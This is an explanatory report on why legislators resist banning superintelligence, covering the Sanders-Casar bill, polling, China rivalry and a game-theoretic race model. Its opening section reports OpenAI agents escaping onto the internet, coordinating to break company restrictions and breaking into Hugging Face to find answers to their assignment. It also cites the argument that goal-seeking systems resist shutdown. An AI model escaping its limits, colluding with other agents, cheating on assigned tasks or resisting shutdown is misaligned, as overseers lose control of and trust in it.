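# Why legislators and officials resist prohibiting superintelligence

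## What would a prohibition do, and who has refused it?

A prohibition on superintelligence would legally forbid anyone to develop AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, either permanently or until certain conditions are met. Polls find wide public support for strict limits of this sort, yet no government has adopted a prohibition. In the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, a bill to create one came out in September 2026 with only two sponsors in Congress. Observers attribute the reluctance to many causes, including rivalry with China, the hope of economic growth, industry money and the fear of looking foolish.

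The case for a ban rests mostly on the fear of loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Developers train a modern system on examples and rewards rather than writing its goals into it line by line, so it may end up pursuing something other than what they meant, in ways their tests miss. A system with almost any goal has some reason to avoid a shutdown, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. People can usually catch these problems and retrain the system as long as they are more capable than it is, but perhaps not if it plans better than they do. The encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban* traces the worry to debates early in this century, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that a self-improving system could quickly become too capable for people to oversee. Many researchers dispute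 at least one of these steps.

A recent episode has made the fear less abstract. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders described how more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, and the episode became public in July 2026. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that it happened during a safety exercise and that the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. The agents were well short of superintelligence, so the episode is good evidence that a developer can lose track of its current systems, but weaker evidence that it would permanently lose control of a much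 stronger one.

### Three policies that are not a prohibition

A good deal of what officials have said against "banning AI" concerns some other policy.

A pause is a temporary halt to developing the most advanced AI, usually until safety rules exist. It would interrupt work that companies are doing today, whereas a ban on superintelligence alone might not affect any AI product now on sale. Someone could support the ban and think the pause is reckless, or the reverse.

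Ordinary safety regulation lets development continue under conditions. S. 2938, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would set up a federal testing programme for advanced AI and fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying a system without complying. It would not limit how capable a system may become.

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed a halt to building data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI systems train and run. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, called it a "reasonable pause to the development of AI", which makes it easy to confuse with a halt to AI development itself. The bill's operative text, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, stops the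 "construction or upgrading" of new AI data-centre projects until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Companies could still train stronger models in their existing centres. The bill's concerns are also broader than loss of control. Its findings, in the version before the U.S. Congress, include Bill Gates's prediction that people "won't be needed for most things" and a reported plan at Amazon to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots.

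Tom's Hardware, in *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*, attributed much of the public backlash against data centres to electricity bills and noise. So a politician who defends a data centre in their home district has taken a side on jobs and power lines, and may have no view on superintelligence.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

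The best-known call for a prohibition is the Statement on Superintelligence, a petition published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and controllably and strong public support for building it. Its more than 100,000 signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research; Steve Bannon, the former White House strategist; and Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Barack Obama.

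The Statement is short and leaves out nearly everything a legislator would have to decide. It does not specify a regulator, a penalty, a test for recognising superintelligence, or what should happen if China declines to join. That made it easy for people with little else in common to sign, but it also means that a signature reveals little about how the same person would vote on an actual bill. Bannon and Rice had both left government years before they signed. The first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios, did so more than ten months after the Statement.

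### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

That politician was Sanders, who announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They released the full text on 23 September.

The Act would permanently forbid any person or company to develop or deploy superintelligence, which it defines to include systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Unlike the Statement, it sets no conditions for lifting the ban. Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", Roll Call reported in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. By that account,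 the Act would also ban systems some way short of superintelligence.

Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that the ban comes with a pause on systems that take 10^25 or more computing operations to train. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify the models it regards as most risky. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, neither of which has a fixed date. A legislator who expects a new cabinet department to take years to set up will expect the pause to last years, whatever the sponsors intend. Casar has stressed that the pause would not cover all AI systems, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

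Once the pause ended, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before starting development and obtain final approval before releasing a system to the public. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their proposal, describes an agency that would monitor the most capable AI at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous abilities such as subverting a shutdown command. A board of outside experts would advise it.

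Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty" (the summary's term), which usually means forced dissolution.

The sponsors think an American law would not be enough, so the Act would make it US policy to seek agreements against superintelligence worldwide, and to use export controls and coordination with allies to the same end. The new department would work on this with the State Department. But the domestic pause would start without waiting for other countries, and Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. Because the Act combines this pause with a ban on superintelligence, their objection does not show whether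 they would accept the ban by itself.

Neither chamber had voted on the bill by early December. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that it was introduced on 3 September, but Sanders's office still called it "forthcoming" that day, and Roll Call described it as "as-yet unnumbered" at the unveiling three weeks later. The launch coverage named only Sanders and Casar as sponsors. Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the elections of 3 November, which improves the prospects of any Democratic AI bill. But Sanders and Casar would have to introduce this one again, because bills that have not become law lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If it passed, President Donald Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber.

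### Who has answered, and what they answered

Trump has come closest to an open refusal. Speaking to the United Nations General Assembly the day before the bill's unveiling, he again opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He was probably talking about leadership in AI generally, because he announced in the same speech that he would call all AI "superintelligence", since "artificial" makes it sound fake. He was not replying to Sanders. Still, his rejection of international control and his view of the technology as a race to be won leave very little room for a prohibition. The British government has not adopted one either, although the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, has debated the idea.

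On the other side, the clearest new endorsement from Congress came the day after the midterms, when Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wrote on X that a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda from its first day in control. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reported that progressives in Congress regard the ban as a top priority for the legislature and for the party's possible presidential candidates. Cappelletti (2026), in the Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quoted two supporters of the bill from inside the industry, a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer, Swante Scholz, was speaking in a personal capacity and thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course.

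A much larger group, between these positions, wants Congress to act on AI but has not said whether that should include a ban. In September, 107 House Democrats, about half the party's members in the chamber, asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards, as Stan reported in *Action, not vacation* (2026). Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, urged lawmakers to "act urgently", according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. It would be a mistake to count any of them as supporting or opposing the prohibition. A month after the election, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described the party's aim in terms that would fit a ban, a pause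 or a testing law equally well.

A few people who don't oppose the bill's purpose have still declined to endorse it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Most of the 535 members of Congress have not had to say even that much, because members don't have to take a position on a bill that never comes to a vote. A member may be silent because they oppose the bill, are undecided, or haven't been asked.

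### How to infer a motive

The reason for a refusal may be unclear even when the refusal itself is not. The most accessible evidence is what officials say. Their stated reasons deserve some weight, because politicians can expect to have their public statements quoted back to them. But politicians choose reasons that sound good, and competition with China sounds better than donors' objections. Reasons supplied by other people are weaker evidence. Sanders told Cappelletti that Trump was "mainly concerned about the economic implications of a slowdown". That may be right, but it is an opponent's guess, and Trump himself talked that week about beating China.

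Private statements, such as leaked messages or remarks in closed meetings, are more reliable in one respect, because the speaker isn't performing for voters. But they usually reach the public through someone who wanted them known, often a campaigner, and officials tend to be agreeable to visitors. A legislator who tells an advocate "I'm with you, but I can't say so" may be confiding a real fear or may just be ending the meeting politely.

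Comparing officials with one another depends less on their candour. If something makes officials refuse a prohibition, those most exposed to it should refuse more often. For example, if close attention to the Chinese threat turns people against limits on AI, then Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, should be warier of limits than most members. Instead, he wants inspections agreed with Beijing. One Democrat proves very little, though, and an inspection deal is not a ban. Comparisons of many officials can also mislead. If members who receive AI industry money oppose limits more than their colleagues do, the money may have changed their minds, or the industry may have given to people who already agreed with it.

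Evidence about a supposed cause is stronger when the cause changes and we can see whether the refusals change with it. The midterms offer such a test. In September Cappelletti said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and from January 2027 Republicans will control neither chamber. If a reintroduced bill stalls under Democratic committee chairs, Republican control cannot have been the only obstacle. The test is imperfect, because Democratic leaders might not give floor time to a bill Trump would veto. The number of cosponsors would be a better measure than the number of votes, because cosponsoring takes no floor time and the president cannot veto it.

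## How far do officials differ from the public?

The gap between Congress and the public looks large in some polls, but its size depends a great deal on the question asked. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act had two sponsors in Congress when it came out. In a poll that month by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, 68% of likely voters supported the act and 25% opposed it. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported majority support among Democrats (72%), independents (70%) and Republicans (63%). In other polls, support for a halt was as low as 21%.

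### What the polls asked

Several of the organisations behind the polls have their own views on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) came out in the same month as the institute's Statement on Superintelligence. It summarised a polling firm's survey, whose full results are in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Four months later, the institute polled voters on the Statement's demand in *AI Principles* (2026). The AI Policy Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI and runs polls on them, published its questions in *AI Toplines* (2026).

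Two more polls date from late September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes one, a survey by Bryson Gillette. The other is *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Quinnipiac University Poll, which is run by a university that is not campaigning.

| Survey | Sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, Sept–Oct 2025 | 2,000 adults | How should "superhuman AI" be developed? | 30% never; about 34% only once shown to be safe and controllable; 5% as quickly as possible |
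| Future of Life Institute, Feb 2026 | 1,004 likely voters | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it? | 69% agree, 9% disagree, 24% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | A ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory guardrails? | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |
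| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams, Sept 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose the Sanders-Casar bill? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos, Sept 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% opposed |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, Sept 2026 | Adults | What should US AI companies do? (four options) | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |

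About two thirds of Americans accept a ban when the only alternative is no ban or no rules. When pollsters add a milder option, between a fifth and a third still choose a halt. The clearest evidence comes from the AI Policy Institute, which asked the same people about the same ban twice and found support 42 points lower when a milder option was available. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% support for a ban as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly concluded in September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

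That reading is a little too strong for superintelligence. The ban in the June survey would have made it illegal "for the time being" to build any AI more powerful than the systems that existed that month, which is closer to a pause on the whole field than to a ban on superintelligence. In the same survey, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed that companies should not build AI "smarter than humans until they can demonstrate they can control them", which is very nearly the Statement's position. Many voters apparently want companies to stop short of superhuman AI and to follow ordinary safety rules for less capable systems, but no poll in the table offered them that combination.

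The February item has its own weakness. Respondents rated a bare principle, that development of superintelligence "should be prohibited" pending "broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably", without hearing a case against it. They had also just answered six questions that contrasted human control and accountability with fast, lightly regulated development. Even so, 24% were unsure. For comparison, 83% agreed with the neighbouring principle that operators must be able to shut powerful systems down promptly, and 14% were unsure.

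Support for a permanent ban, which Sanders and Casar propose, is harder to measure. The 64% in the Future of Life Institute's headline combines the 30% who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once someone had shown it to be safe. The Data for Progress question covered a temporary pause and a permanent ban together, so respondents could not express support for only one.

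The evidence that the public wants more AI regulation in general is stronger. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,330 adults, which the university centre ran in February and March 2026. The Center asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. "Too little" was the answer of 65% of respondents and 53% of Republicans, while 8% of respondents said "too much". In a second wave in June and July, reported in the Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% answered "too little", a change within the margin of error.

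An official who votes against a ban but for mandatory safety standards therefore agrees with most voters, at least according to the AI Policy Institute's figures. Congress has not passed such standards either. The clearest gap between Washington and the public is over ordinary regulation. There is also a gap over prohibition, but its size is uncertain.

### When the question mentions China or lost benefits

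Officials often justify their caution about limiting AI with the race argument, the claim that a country that restrains its own AI gives a rival, usually China, a decisive advantage. Voters find this fairly persuasive. In a 2025 survey by Bryson Gillette, 59% called competing with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 67% said the same of solving major scientific challenges. Yet 64% wanted to wait for proof of safety or never build it. Because the 59% and 64% add up to 123%, at least 23% of respondents must have held both views.

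Including the opposing argument in a poll question seems to lower support, though supporters still outnumber opponents. The AI Policy Institute asked about working with other countries on shared safety standards, and told respondents that opponents fear slowing progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Overall, 55% were in favor and 26% were opposed. Among Republicans, 49% were in favor and 33% were opposed. Government testing of advanced models had 59% support and 23% opposition when the question included critics' claim that it could slow American development. The survey's three statements about keeping AI under control included no counterargument, and each received more than 80% support. But these are different policies, and some would have been less popular however the pollster had worded the questions.

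In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI development that manages risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). It is easy to agree with the word "careful", and respondents could choose that option without accepting that they might fall behind.

None of these surveys isolated the effect of the race argument, which would require describing a superintelligence ban to every respondent and adding the China objection for a random half. Officials who believe that support for a ban would collapse once opponents raised this objection could be right, but the closest available evidence suggests that a smaller majority would still support it.

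### The seven-country experiment

People who rate policies one at a time can favour safety and innovation equally. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a conjoint experiment to make people choose between the two. They surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

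Each respondent saw two hypothetical proposals for regulating AI side by side, picked one, and rated both on a scale from 1 to 7. The proposals differed on three features: whether the aim was innovation or safety, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because the features varied independently, the effect of aiming for safety rather than innovation can be measured by subtracting how often people chose innovation proposals from how often they chose safety proposals. People who dislike international rules, for instance, don't distort the result, because such rules accompany safety and innovation about equally often.

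Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, or roughly 56% to 44% in a two-way choice. This preference was about four times as large as either the preference for governments over firms or the preference for international over national rules. It held for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and did not vary with left-right ideology.

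Results varied more between countries. Britain, Germany and the United States had the strongest preference for safety. In China the estimate pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. The publics least keen on international governance are therefore those of the two countries whose governments would matter most to a treaty. None of the proposals was a ban, and none concerned superintelligence. The experiment is evidence about how people trade safety against innovation in general, which is only part of what a prohibition would require of them.

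Lundgren and Tallberg also compared respondents by social position. Those who combined high education, high income and a managerial or professional job preferred safety less strongly than everyone else, and preferred government authority over company authority more strongly. These people are not officials, but most national legislators would fit the description, so part of the difference between legislators and voters may come from the sort of people who become legislators, independently of lobbying. That part could only be small, because the high-status group still leaned towards safety, and its preference for government control ought to make it more open to a new regulator.

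Not every survey finds that wealthier, more educated people worry less about AI. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on how much they knew about what AI can already do. The top scorers had above-average incomes and education, and 72% of them wanted superhuman AI delayed until proven safe or never built, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. But people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually open to unrestricted development. If legislators are more like these self-described experts than the top scorers, perhaps because the people who brief them on AI work in the industry, that would affect their views more than their income does.

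Direct evidence about officials is thinner and older. A survey of US local policymakers ran in 2022 and 2023, before and after the public had got used to ChatGPT. Most supported government oversight of AI and favoured policies on data privacy, AI-related unemployment, safety and fairness. Democrats were more consistent supporters, but Republicans moved towards majority support between the two waves. Many policymakers also felt underprepared and too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Local officials do not decide whether a company may train a frontier model, and the AI systems they were reacting to are now several generations old. Still, their answers give some reason to doubt that holding office by itself turns people against regulation.

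### Why a majority may not be enough

American legislatures often fail to enact popular proposals. The best-known evidence is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), in which the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed policy changes covered by polls between 1981 and 2002. They compared what middle-income people, affluent people and organised interest groups wanted with what the federal government did in the following four years. After accounting for the affluent and the interest groups, they found that the preferences of middle-income people had almost no independent effect on policy. Change was also difficult in general, and proposals with 80% support became policy only about 43% of the time.

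Critics have attacked the first finding more than the second. Omar Bashir argued in 2015, using simulated data, that the statistical test would greatly underestimate average citizens' influence even if they had a lot of it. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien pointed out that majorities of middle-income and rich people agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%, a much smaller advantage than the original result suggests.

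For superintelligence, the dispute over the influence of the rich matters less than the bias towards the status quo, because high-status people lean the same way as others on AI safety. Proposals with 80% support fail more often than not over four years, so it is unsurprising that one with 68% support has not become law after three months. The shortage of sponsors is harder to explain this way, because legislators can add their names without a vote.

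One likely reason is low salience, which means that voters give the issue little weight when they vote, whatever they think about it. *The Argument*, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not name AI. By subtraction, only about 2% of voters did both, or about one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, which is hardly more than the share of all voters who named AI. A legislator who ignores these voters' views on superintelligence will therefore lose few of their votes over it.

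Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move fast. The poll predates the July news about OpenAI's runaway agents, so AI may rank higher now. The autumn figures from the Quinnipiac University Poll can't show whether it does, because they measure how worried people are about AI rather than how they rank it against other issues. In September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share little changed since March.

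Voters also have trouble punishing one party for inaction when they don't trust the other to do better, which has mostly left both parties with little to fear so far. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found little confidence in either party to manage AI. In the spring survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 24% thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, the highest share giving that answer for any of eight policy areas. Annenberg's Matt Levendusky saw an opportunity for whichever party could persuade the public that it had the right approach.

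Politicians of both parties were willing to restrain the AI industry once enough voters objected to data centres being built near their homes. Between the two waves in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's data, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, and by summer 44% were strongly opposed. In August, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) described possible presidential candidates who avoided backing a moratorium but had turned hard against data centres. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois revoked their tax breaks, and the administration of Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania attacked "irresponsible" projects. Both had reversed earlier positions. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on new centres. Acting against data centres is also easier than banning superintelligence,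 since a governor can use state powers to go after a tax break, while a national ban has to get through Congress.

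## Why does rivalry with China count against a prohibition?

Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, made one of the bluntest versions of the race argument during the fight over data centres. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026 to halt data-centre construction, he replied on X that "a moratorium is China First", Fox News reported. He would accept "appropriate guardrails" as long as they did not let China win on AI. He was responding to the data-centre bill, six months before the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, so his post does not establish his position on prohibiting superintelligence.

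The race argument applies to the two bills differently. A freeze on data centres would set the United States back immediately, because they run every kind of AI, commercial and military, whereas a ban on superintelligence would prohibit a system that nobody has built. But a country that falls behind on data centres can build more later, while it may never catch up if a rival reaches superintelligence first.

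The data-centre bill also partly answered Fetterman. It would have stopped exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable regulation, which would presumably have cut China off from American chips until it adopted such rules. When a reporter raised China at the launch, Sanders said that "in a sane world" the leaders of the two countries would sit down to avoid creating a technology that could destroy humanity. His answer left open what the United States should do if China declined.

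### The argument at its strongest

Vice President JD Vance has applied the argument to a pause on AI itself. In May 2025, *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could call a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then be "enslaved" to AI that Beijing controlled. He raised this objection without denying that AI could be dangerous.

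President Trump made the argument more confidently in his speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026. He declared that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and added that "we're leading now over China by a lot" and would keep it that way, according to Roll Call. *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted a second reason, that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". He promised that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely. He also dismissed the warnings of AI safety advocates by likening them to warnings about climate change, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

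The proposals Trump turned down at the UN that day were much milder than a ban, and Xinhua's account doesn't mention anyone asking him for one. Secretary-General António Guterres wanted the leading AI countries to share information about new safety risks, and called for a multilateral framework to manage them. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil called for regulation of AI and the big technology companies.

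The officials' combined argument is roughly that the first country to build a working superintelligence could gain a lead that others can't close, because the system could do research, plan military operations and break into computer networks better than any human staff. An American law would bind American companies, which are ahead, and leave Chinese companies free to continue. If the technology is as dangerous as Sanders thinks, a developer that Congress cannot inspect or fine would create the same danger a little later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a related point about today's systems in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), calling the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use to break into computers.

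In Britain, a similar argument has been made about the United States. The House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence on 29 January 2026 (speeches republished by the website Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but not possible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI while Trump was president and would probably obstruct others who tried. She wanted Britain to start with steps it could take alone, such as requiring researchers to tell the government what they are working on and companies to report how they use AI.

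Neville-Jones had every reason to support a ban except that she did not expect it to work, so it would be wrong to count her as an opponent of prohibition. In her account, the United States, rather than China, makes restraint futile.

### A two-country example

A small example from game theory helps show what the race argument assumes. Suppose two countries each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to build superintelligence. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one builds, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both build, neither gains an advantage. If either builds, there is also a probability *q* of a catastrophe in which both countries each lose a further 100. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

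The table gives the average result for one of the countries.

| Its choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 − 100*q* |
| Build | 10 − 100*q* | −100*q* |

If the rival builds, the country does better by building too, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe either way and building avoids the loss of 10. If the rival holds back, building is worth 10 − 100*q*, which is positive when *q* is below 0.1.

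So when the risk is under 10%, each country builds regardless of what the other does. At a risk of 5%, both build and both end up with −5, although each would have had 0 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back doesn't solve it, since each side would gain by breaking the promise.

The incentives change when the risk is above 10%. At a risk of 20%, a country that builds alone gets −10, which is worse than the 0 it gets from mutual restraint, so neither side wants to break a deal that the other is keeping. But mutual building is also stable, because each country gets −20 from it and would get −30 if it stopped alone. The outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

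If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, and the risk is *q*, holding back is the better choice when *p* × *q* is more than 0.1. At a risk of 50%, a one-in-five chance that the rival will hold back is enough. At 20%, the country needs to think this more likely than not, and at 12% it has to be about 83% sure. Below 10%, no amount of trust is enough.

A legislator might reasonably object that living under Chinese superintelligence would be much worse than −10 on a scale where extinction is −100. Vance's word "enslaved" implies as much. If being left behind is −50 and the other values stay the same, a country facing a 20% risk of extinction must be 83% sure that its rival will also hold back, rather than 50%, before it does so itself. Someone who greatly fears both China and catastrophe may therefore still refuse to stop first.

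Much of the disagreement between Trump and Sanders about China therefore comes down to *q*, the likelihood of losing control of superintelligence. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins" is true only if the winner can control what it has built. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, the Labour peer who opened the Lords debate, argued that no nation, including Trump's America and China, has an interest in losing control of its military systems or critical infrastructure. If he is right about how likely that is, winning the race would bring little real advantage, but Trump's position follows if the risk is a fraction of a percent.

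### When a second builder adds to the risk

So far in the example, the risk has been the same whether one country builds superintelligence or two. This favours the race argument, because joining in then does no further harm once the rival has started.

But two competing developers may each cut their safety testing short for fear that the other will finish first. Hunt said this is already happening among AI companies, each feeling compelled to move faster because its competitors do. Two separate projects also give two chances for something to go wrong.

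Suppose the risk is 15% if one country builds and 30% if both do. If the rival builds, joining in yields −30 and staying out yields −25, with 10 lost from being left behind and 15 from the risk. If the rival holds back, building alone yields −5 and staying out yields 0. Restraint is now the better choice whatever the rival does, even without a treaty or trust.

In general, a country with these payoffs should hold back when its own decision to build would add more than 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If the rival has already started, only the *extra* risk from a second builder counts, however high the risk from the first. An official can therefore believe superintelligence is very likely to end in disaster and still favour building it, if they think China will build it anyway and an American project would make little difference to the outcome.

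If the risk is 5% with one builder and 20% with two, the incentives are different again. Each country would like to be the only builder, but neither wants to join a rival that has already committed itself. The advantage then goes to whichever side convinces the other that it will never stop. Trump's statement to the United Nations that the United States intends to win would be a sensible move in that situation, though he may simply have meant it.

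Bessent's view leads to the opposite conclusion. If American AI can protect against Chinese AI, then American restraint makes the world less safe when China keeps building. This argument holds up reasonably well for cyberattacks with current models. For superintelligence, it requires that an American developer in a hurry could keep control of a system more capable than its own staff. OpenAI's runaway agents are slight evidence against that, since OpenAI is one of the developers that would have to provide the protection.

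Real governments are in a somewhat different position, because they choose repeatedly, can partly see what the other is doing, and contain people who disagree with each other. Visibility matters most. Suppose each country could catch the other cheating early enough to cut both the cheat's gain and the victim's loss from 10 to 2. Mutual restraint would then become stable at a risk of 2% instead of 10%, and at a risk of 20%, a one-in-ten chance that the rival would act in good faith would be enough to justify restraint. Good monitoring can therefore replace most of the trust that restraint would otherwise require. There is disagreement about whether such monitoring is technically achievable. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, told the Lords after consulting colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute that a moratorium would be unenforceable.

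### Is China trying to build superintelligence?

The race argument depends on there being a rival that would go on to build superintelligence if America stopped. China is certainly competing in AI, but that competition is broader than a race to build superintelligence.

Some Chinese companies say they aim to build superintelligence. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the technology group Alibaba, told its cloud-computing conference in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, a system that improves itself and surpasses humans. The government's published plans from around that time focused more on the use of AI across the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets for how widely AI should be used by 2027 and 2030, which China could meet without building a superhuman system. The speech and the policy are both more than a year old, and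 a secret state project would not appear in either.

In the summer of 2026, Chinese state media and commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI, and mostly agreed that this would push Chinese firms to build an AI industry that didn't depend on American suppliers, according to Asia Times (2026). They also thought the Trump administration had asked for talks because it feared losing the race, and they cited the AI partnerships that China had signed with 28 countries in July. Some people in the United States likewise describe China as the worried side.

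President Xi Jinping has spoken more favorably about limits on AI than Trump has. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the US and China had the capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took to mean no new guardrails, though read literally the phrase would describe a freeze. In Shenzhen in November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump again opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

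Xi's words are weak evidence about what China would sign. A country can commit to human control and still build superintelligence if it believes it can control the result. Because China is behind, it also has an obvious reason to recommend restraint to the United States. This makes Xi's sincerity about safety harder to judge, but it also means China might accept a mutual halt out of self-interest, to stop the Americans from pulling further ahead.

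China has not publicly proposed prohibiting superintelligence, nor has it publicly refused an American proposal to do so, because Trump has not made one. Officials who say that China will never agree to limits are therefore claiming more than they know, as are campaigners who treat Xi's phrase as an offer.

### How large is the American lead?

Trump's "by a lot" is hard to check without knowing what he was measuring. Bessent estimated in November that China was "probably many years behind" on chips. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get with a licence was the H200, which he described as second-tier. They had ordered few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips.

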